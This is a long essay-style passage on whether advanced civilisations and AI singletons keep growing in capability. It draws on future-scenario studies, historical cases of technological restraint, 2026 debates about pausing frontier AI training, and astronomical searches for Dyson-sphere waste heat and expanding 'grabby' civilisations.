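An intelligence needs to be highly capable to survive natural disasters, but it doesn't need to grow more capable forever. Suppose disasters ten times as violent are a tenth as common. Then an intelligence that prepares for the worst disaster of the next billion years, instead of the next million, has to withstand one about a thousand times as violent. Once it can, it will need little more capability to survive a second billion years.

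Threats from inside depend on how capable the inhabitants are. A guard who can outwit today's prisoners can still outwit them in a million years if neither changes. A singleton that lets its inhabitants improve has to improve too, so Bostrom's fossilised world would take less intelligence to govern than the freer one he prefers.

Threats from other civilisations are the best reason for a singleton to keep growing, because it can't know how advanced a distant rival will be when they meet. If there is a ceiling on technology, as the completion conjecture implies, the singleton could reach it and know that no rival had better technology, though a rival might still have more territory. If there is no ceiling, any level it stops at could be too low.

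Growth can also be dangerous. Suppose a singleton has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying out each year, and an upgrade to its mind would halve that risk but has a 1% chance of killing it. The lower risk would take about 200,000 years to make up for the danger of the upgrade, so a patient singleton should accept it. If the yearly risk were 1 in a billion, the same upgrade would take 20 million years to make up for its danger. The safer an intelligence becomes, the stronger its reason to stay the same, unless upgrades become safer just as fast.

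### Ten futures for Earth

Jacob Haqq-Misra, George Profitiliotis and Ravi Kopparapu developed the ten scenarios for Earth's next thousand years in the first study of the series, *Projections of Earth's technosphere*. They described possible futures by eight features, such as whether resources are scarce, how many people rule and where most technology is located. These features could be combined into 5,760 futures. The researchers then removed those with incompatible features, such as rule by one person in a society without a hierarchy. The AI model Claude drafted descriptions and arguments for and against each pairing of features, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the decisions.

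After merging similar cases, they had ten futures left. For each one, they wrote a history, worked out how people would meet their needs and estimated the population of every settled planet and moon.

| Scenario | Population | Energy use after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 10 billion | Stable |
| Transhumanism | 40 billion | Stable |
| Out of Eden | 30 billion | Stable |
| Living with the Land | 400 million | Stable after a collapse |
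| Restoration | 4 billion | Stable after a collapse |
| Ouroboros | 30 billion | Alternates between growth and collapse |
| Big Brother is Watching | 30 billion | Growing by 0.12% a year |
| Wild West | 100 billion | Growing by 0.26% a year |
| Sword of Damocles | 200 billion | Growing by 0.35% a year |
| Deus Ex Machina | 200 trillion | Growing by 0.98% a year |

Energy use has stopped growing in five of the ten scenarios. Only "Deus Ex Machina", in which artificial minds leave Earth and build huge structures across the solar system, comes close to the 1% annual growth that Kardashev assumed.

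These results are less informative about capability than they look. The researchers assumed that everyone uses 75 gigajoules a year, the same estimate Kopparapu and colleagues used for the solar panels, so differences in the energy column only reflect differences in population. Societies with stable energy use can also be very different. People in "Transhumanism" have redesigned the biosphere, made Mars habitable and begun to merge with their technology, while those in "Living with the Land" have given up most of what their ancestors could do.

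None of the five stable societies has a single ruler, and four of them spread power widely and have plenty of resources. The only autocracy of the ten scenarios, "Big Brother is Watching", is still growing, and the researchers expect it to collapse because its government is unstable. It is also the only scenario they think could not continue for geological ages. This doesn't contradict Bostrom, since a world democracy can be a singleton, but it suggests that concentrating power in one person may not make an order last.

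The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from how often a feature appears, so the fact that half the scenarios are stable does not mean that stability has a 50% chance. They ruled out human extinction from the start and acknowledge that another team using the same method might describe different worlds. The scenarios also look only a thousand years ahead, a thousandth of the million years considered above. The researchers think their method might work for 10,000 years, but beyond 100,000 it would need to account for the evolution of people and their needs.

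### Restraint with rivals nearby

"Out of Eden" includes a group on Earth that limits its own growth while another group expands through space. The scenario works because the expanding group leaves Earth alone, but real societies have seldom been able to count on being left alone.

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. The shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking, but the historian David Howell and others have shown that guns remained common, especially in villages, where farmers used them to drive off boar and deer. Lords also kept guns in their arsenals. Even so, Japan is a popular example of a country that gave up a powerful technology. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan chose to return to the sword after adopting guns, and suggested that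 the modern world could learn from this.

Japan largely stopped improving its guns. Those it had in 1850 were much like those of 1600, while Europe's had changed greatly. The shogunate had ended the civil wars, and no foreign power was trying to invade, so better guns had little use. This is better evidence that a society can stay the same when it has no serious rivals than that it can hold back when it has them. American warships arrived in 1853. In 1866 a rebellious domain armed with imported rifles defeated the shogunate's forces, and within two years the shogunate had fallen.

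Biological weapons are a closer test, because the rivalry was intense when the United States gave them up. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the country destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from one of its military laboratories and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well.

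The United States kept its agreement to give up biological weapons and did not lose the Cold War. But it gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons and its military doubted that germs would be much use. Giving up a weapon that could decide a war would have been much harder, especially with no way to check what the other side was doing.

### The AI delays of 2026

AI developers face this difficulty now. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. A few weeks later, after some companies had temporarily changed their pace, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that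 slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable and should apply to all the leading developers.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because, he says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

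The effect on AI progress may be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which implies that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research and development continues during the six weeks, and any better methods found in that time can go into the delayed model.

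Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that AI that can do nearly all office work would arrive about 3.5 to 5 months later with the longer wait, and about four weeks later with the 14-day wait if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Like Lifland, Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates aren't independent. But both fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei earlier suggested could greatly reduce the risk.

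Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland and the AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If that failed and China was determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Even their preferred agreement would hold back the most dangerous AI only until developers knew how to build it safely. They and Amodei disagree about how fast AI should become more capable, but neither side proposes keeping it at one level for good.

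## What the sky shows

Some civilisations could be far older than humanity, so astronomers can look now for the results of long growth. If lasting intelligences usually grow and expand, and many of them are within view, some should use enough energy or build on a large enough scale for telescopes to notice. Astronomers have not confirmed any such civilisation. How strongly this counts against growth depends on how many intelligences are within view, which nobody knows.

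Let N be the average number of lasting intelligences within view, and g the share of them that grow visibly. If each grows or fails to grow independently of the others, the chance of seeing none is about

e^(−gN).

| Share that grow visibly (g) | N = 0.1 | N = 10 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 99% | 37% | practically zero |
| 100% | 90% | 0.005% | practically zero |

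If N, the expected number of lasting intelligences, is 0.1, we should expect an empty sky even if all of them grow, so we can learn almost nothing from it about g, the fraction that grow. If N is 10, an empty sky is about 20,000 times as likely when 1% of them grow as when all of them do. If N is 1,000, an empty sky would be surprising unless fewer than about 0.3% grow. We can conclude from an empty sky, with 95% confidence, that gN is below about 3, but we can't tell whether there are many intelligences that stay small or hardly any at all.

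The formula also holds only if astronomers would recognise growth when they saw it. If they would notice only a fraction d of the growing civilisations, the chance of silence rises to e^(−dgN).

### Searching for waste heat

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for civilisations that surround their stars with energy collectors. Astronomers call these structures Dyson spheres, though a swarm of separate satellites is more plausible than a solid shell. The collectors would absorb starlight and release the same energy as heat. Collectors at about 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, would glow brightest in the mid-infrared, at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. A star or galaxy with many collectors would therefore look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared.

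Dust, like a civilisation that runs on starlight, absorbs the light and re-emits the energy as infrared, so it is the main source of false alarms in searches for such civilisations. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (Wright and colleagues, 2014) argued that civilisations spanning a whole galaxy may be easier to tell from natural sources than those around single stars. Galaxies are also promising targets because settlers could cross one quickly by astronomical standards. At a hundredth of the speed of light, crossing the Milky Way takes about ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age, so most galaxies should be either unsettled or fully settled.

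Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in part III of the same series, used NASA's WISE infrared telescope to survey about 100,000 galaxies. None turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared light. Fifty were bright enough for the share to exceed half, but these included well-known dusty galaxies such as Arp 220, where new stars are forming rapidly. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) added a check for such cases. Star formation produces radio waves and infrared light in a fairly steady ratio, but waste heat would add only infrared. The paper concludes that galaxy-wide civilisations are very rare or do not exist.

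In a more recent survey, *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) report a much stricter limit. They conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies turn 21% or more of a typical galaxy's starlight into heat at 300 degrees. They treated all the mid-infrared light from each of 19,617 galaxies as possible waste heat to get an upper bound for each, then applied the rule that finding nothing in N galaxies puts the true share below 3/N. But they counted only galaxies faint enough to rule out, so the method could never have produced a detection. Their figures imply that about 1,000 galaxies were too bright to count. Dust and young stars probably explain the extra light, but without that assumption the limit is closer to 5%.

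Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in part V of the Ĝ series, make a similar criticism and add that Huang and colleagues discarded galaxies whose colours resemble those an inhabited galaxy might have. Their search covered only 129 galaxies but examined each much more closely. They modelled the light from each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole at up to 24 wavelengths, and asked whether adding waste heat improved the fit. When they added artificial swarms to copies of the data, the method could detect a swarm that used 4 to 5% of the starlight in an old, quiet galaxy, but in a spiral galaxy with many young stars the swarm had to use about 20%. They could explain the light from all 129 galaxies without waste heat. At 95% confidence, fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that use a quarter of their starlight.

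These limits apply to the fraction of galaxies that have a lasting intelligence multiplied by g, the fraction of those intelligences that grow. Suppose one galaxy in a thousand has a lasting intelligence. The 129 galaxies would then contain 0.13 on average, so finding nothing would be likely even if every lasting intelligence grew. Griffith and colleagues' 100,000 galaxies would contain about 100, which would put g below 3%, but only for civilisations that capture nearly all of a galaxy's light.

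Growth also has to be enormous before this method can detect it. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in a neighbouring galaxy, the Large Magellanic Cloud, using the same method to study the region around the Sun. The astronomer would confidently detect humanity only after humanity had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years. If humanity used a trillion times as much energy as it does now, that would still be only 5% of the Sun's output, and the astronomer would not notice it.

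### Ten suspicious stars

Searches closer to Earth can detect much smaller projects. Griffith and colleagues describe an earlier search that found no nearly complete Dyson sphere around any of 545 stars within about 80 light-years, and another of 11,000 infrared sources, in which the best candidates mostly turned out to be dusty or ageing stars.

The best-known candidates come from a Swedish-led search. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, picked seven out of about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. All seven are red dwarfs, small stars much dimmer than the Sun, and their extra infrared light would fit swarms that capture 7 to 17% of the starlight. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, studied these and three similar stars that had narrowly missed the original selection. The stars themselves looked ordinary, and the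 four or so with good spectra showed no sign of being young, as stars with thick dust disks usually are.

Within weeks of the original announcement, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) had offered another explanation in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*. They found radio sources close to three of the stars and suggested that distant, dusty galaxies lay almost directly behind them. WISE images are too blurred to separate a star from such a galaxy. Follow-up has mostly supported this explanation.

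| Candidate | Evidence of a background galaxy by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| G | Confirmed by radio telescopes |
| D, E | Confirmed by the James Webb Space Telescope |
| B, C | Strong |
| A | Suggestive |
| H, J | Marginal |
| F, I | None so far |

The lack of evidence for contamination of F and I does not rule it out. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, also found no obvious contamination of D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in a further *Project Hephaistos* paper, then photographed both with the Webb telescope and saw a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere would have been at least a hundred times closer and would have looked like part of the star.

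Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the original team underestimated this problem. The chance of a suitable galaxy lying behind any given star was about 1 in 80,000. The team applied that chance only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the two longest wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. But WISE had detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Applying the chance to all five million stars gives about 60 coincidences, though other checks would have removed many of them.

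### If growth is normal but intelligence is rare

An empty sky is compatible with the claim if N is small enough. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) make the most detailed case for this in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it keeps expanding at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls and prevents new civilisations like ours from arising there.

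The argument starts from how early humanity appeared. If intelligence takes n very unlikely steps, as Brandon Carter suggested, the chance of completing them all rises with the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. If their planets are habitable for most of that time, over 99% of advanced life should appear later than now. Grabby civilisations would explain why humanity is so early, because they would soon fill the universe and a species like ours would have to appear before then or not at all.

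The model has three parameters, and the team estimates each from a different observation:

- The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history. In Carter's model, the gaps between steps, and the time left over at the end, are all about equal on average. Earth took about 0.4 billion years to produce life and has about 1.1 billion habitable years left. These figures imply 12.5 and 3.9 steps, and the team uses 6 as a middle value.
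- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from treating humanity's date as a typical time for one to begin.
- Their speed comes from the fact that we don't see them. Slow expansion would leave large altered regions in our sky. If they travel at more than about three-quarters of the speed of light, they would usually arrive soon after we could first see them.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

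The puzzle that motivates the model may not be real. If planets around small stars are uninhabitable and no planet supports life for more than ten billion years, humanity is among the earliest 11% or so, which needs no special explanation. Other researchers have challenged the idea of hard steps. Grabby civilisations also grow by definition, so the model can't show that growth is normal.

In the grabby aliens model, if quiet civilisations last a million years on average, the chance of one becoming grabby must be below about 1 in 10,000 for even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy. For one to exist there now, the chance must be below about 1 in 10 million. So if the model is right and this kind of growth is at all common among civilisations, there are no others in our galaxy now.

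*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reaches a similar result without assuming hard steps or visible changes. It assumes that each galaxy has a small, constant chance of launching something, such as self-copying probes, that spreads in all directions and leaves no room for new observers. If X is the expected number of launches that could have reached a typical galaxy by now, the share of galaxies already taken is 1 − e^(−X). At a tenth of the speed of light, half of all galaxies would be taken if just one in a million had ever made such a launch. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

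Earth's survival doesn't show that such launches are rarer still, because even in a universe that was 99.9% full, everyone like us would live in the remaining 0.1% and find their surroundings empty. The formula for silence doesn't apply here, since it holds only if someone would be around to look whatever happened. Kipping notes that if our existence favours a universe with many observers, which is disputed, the best guess is a universe about 63% full. A much lower launch rate would produce too few civilisations, and a much higher one would leave them too little space.

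Expansion might also be common but hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that loud, galaxy-wide civilisations are rare or absent, but questions Hanson and colleagues' assumption that expanding civilisations would be easy to see. If expansion can be quiet, the infrared surveys are not evidence against it, but supporters of this idea then need another way to detect it.

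### If growth does not last

In 2009, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed the "sustainability solution" to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no one else if intelligence is common. They argued that the paradox assumes exponential growth, which may be unsustainable for any civilisation. If so, civilisations that attempted it would have collapsed, and the survivors would have grown slowly or stopped growing. Seeing no one would then be evidence against rapid expansion but not against intelligence elsewhere.

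The best support for this comes from the waste-heat limits calculated by Mullan and Haqq-Misra and by Balbi and Lingam, because they apply to any civilisation that stays on its planet, whatever it values. Mullan and Haqq-Misra call the solution a compelling possibility. Gurovich offers the slow growth of humanity's energy use as a reason nobody has found a Dyson sphere. But a civilisation could move its industry into space, so the solution works only if nearly all civilisations (at least 997 if N is 1,000) fail or decline to do so.

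Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, mention the simpler possibility that technology has a ceiling not far above humanity's present level. Every civilisation would then stop advancing before it became visible. This would explain the silence even if N were very large, but it would be a coincidence that humanity came so close to the limit just as it began looking for other civilisations.

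Blanco and colleagues suggest that the silence may reflect repeated collapses that leave civilisations active only part of the time, and not a lack of intelligent life. Their least active civilisation was active 38% of the time. If every civilisation were active that little, the number we could see would fall by less than a factor of three. Collapse could explain much more of the silence if it also kept every civilisation from growing large, as repeated losses of technology would.

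### If growth turns inward

A civilisation could also grow more capable without using more energy, and so without becoming visible. Gurovich notes that in 1998 the physicist John Barrow proposed ranking civilisations by how small a thing they can manipulate, from ordinary objects down through molecules and atoms to the structure of space and time. Advancing on this scale need not produce extra heat.

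The futurist John Smart took this much further in his transcension hypothesis of 2012. Computers have become smaller, denser and more efficient, and Smart expects every advanced civilisation to continue in that direction until it lives in something like a black hole and effectively leaves the visible universe. He predicts that a civilisation's radio signals will reliably stop once it is advanced enough. The trend in computing is real, but no known physics shows that a mind could live in such a place. A civilisation that prefers small machines could also still use more of them. If one civilisation in a thousand also wanted distant stars, it could fill a galaxy while the others turned inward.

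Milan Ćirković's argument from efficiency depends less on speculative physics. In 2006 Ćirković and Robert Bradbury suggested that advanced civilisations would care mainly about computing. They expected such civilisations to move to the cold outer parts of the galaxy, because Landauer's limit falls with temperature. Ćirković later contrasted an empire that keeps acquiring resources with a compact "city-state" that uses its resources well.

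Cold machines would also be harder to find. A radiator at 30 degrees above absolute zero needs 10,000 times the area of one at 300 degrees to release the same power, and it shines mostly at wavelengths of about 100 micrometres, beyond WISE's range. Curtis and colleagues' limits apply only to swarms warmer than about 100 degrees. They cite a search of roughly three million galaxies that found none completely enclosed by very cold material, but that search would have missed a civilisation using only a few per cent of its galaxy's starlight.

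A patient civilisation might also stay inconspicuous by collecting energy only from small red stars. Curtis and colleagues point out that most of a galaxy's light comes from a few bright stars that burn out quickly, while its small red stars are far more numerous and last much longer. Using only the small stars would leave most of the galaxy's light unchanged.

### If growth is waiting

The aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through the summer, also begins with the advantage of cold. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković proposed it in 2017. The radiation that fills the universe is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it will cool toward about 10⁻³⁰ degrees as the universe expands. By Landauer's limit, a civilisation that saved its energy until then could erase about 10³⁰ times more bits than it could now. It might therefore secure a large territory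 early, shut down and wait. While it waited, it would be extremely capable but would have done almost nothing with that capability.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the calculation wrongly assumes a computer has to dump its disorder into the background radiation. The universe today has vast amounts of matter that is not yet fully disordered, and a computer can use this matter to erase one bit for each bit of order it uses up, at any temperature. Waiting for the background to cool doesn't improve that rate, so the promised gain disappears. A civilisation might still delay for other reasons, such as caution, but it would have to leave guards awake, since an active rival could take its territory while it slept.

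### Which civilisations we would find first

If astronomers find a civilisation, it will probably be a long-lived one, even if most are not. Suppose 99 out of every 100 civilisations last 1,000 years and the other lasts a million. The long-lived ones would then make up about 91% of the civilisations that exist at any given moment, because each is around for longer.

David Kipping, Adam Frank and Caleb Scharf calculated in 2020 that if the chance of contact is proportional to how long a civilisation lasts, those we detect will be twice as old on average as civilisations in general. They assumed that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, in which short ones are the most common. In 2021 Amedeo Balbi and Ćirković treated longevity as the most important factor in the search, and stressed that the detectable sign has to last, whether or not the civilisation does. A swarm of abandoned energy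 collectors could outlive its builders, while a civilisation could survive for a billion years after its radio transmitters stopped working.

This sampling effect depends only on how long civilisations last. Long-lived civilisations would be overrepresented for as long as they remained detectable, even if they had settled at humanity's present level or lost most of their technology. Finding an old civilisation would therefore be evidence that some intelligences last, but to know whether it had grown more capable, we would need to learn what it could do and, ideally, what it could do earlier.

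Searches are also biased towards powerful civilisations. A signal 100 times as strong can be detected ten times as far away, and therefore across 1,000 times the volume of space. If one civilisation in 100 had a signal that strong and the rest were equally weak, the strong ones would make up about 91% of those within range of our telescopes. The first civilisation we find is therefore likely to be unusually conspicuous, even if nearly all the others stopped growing long ago.
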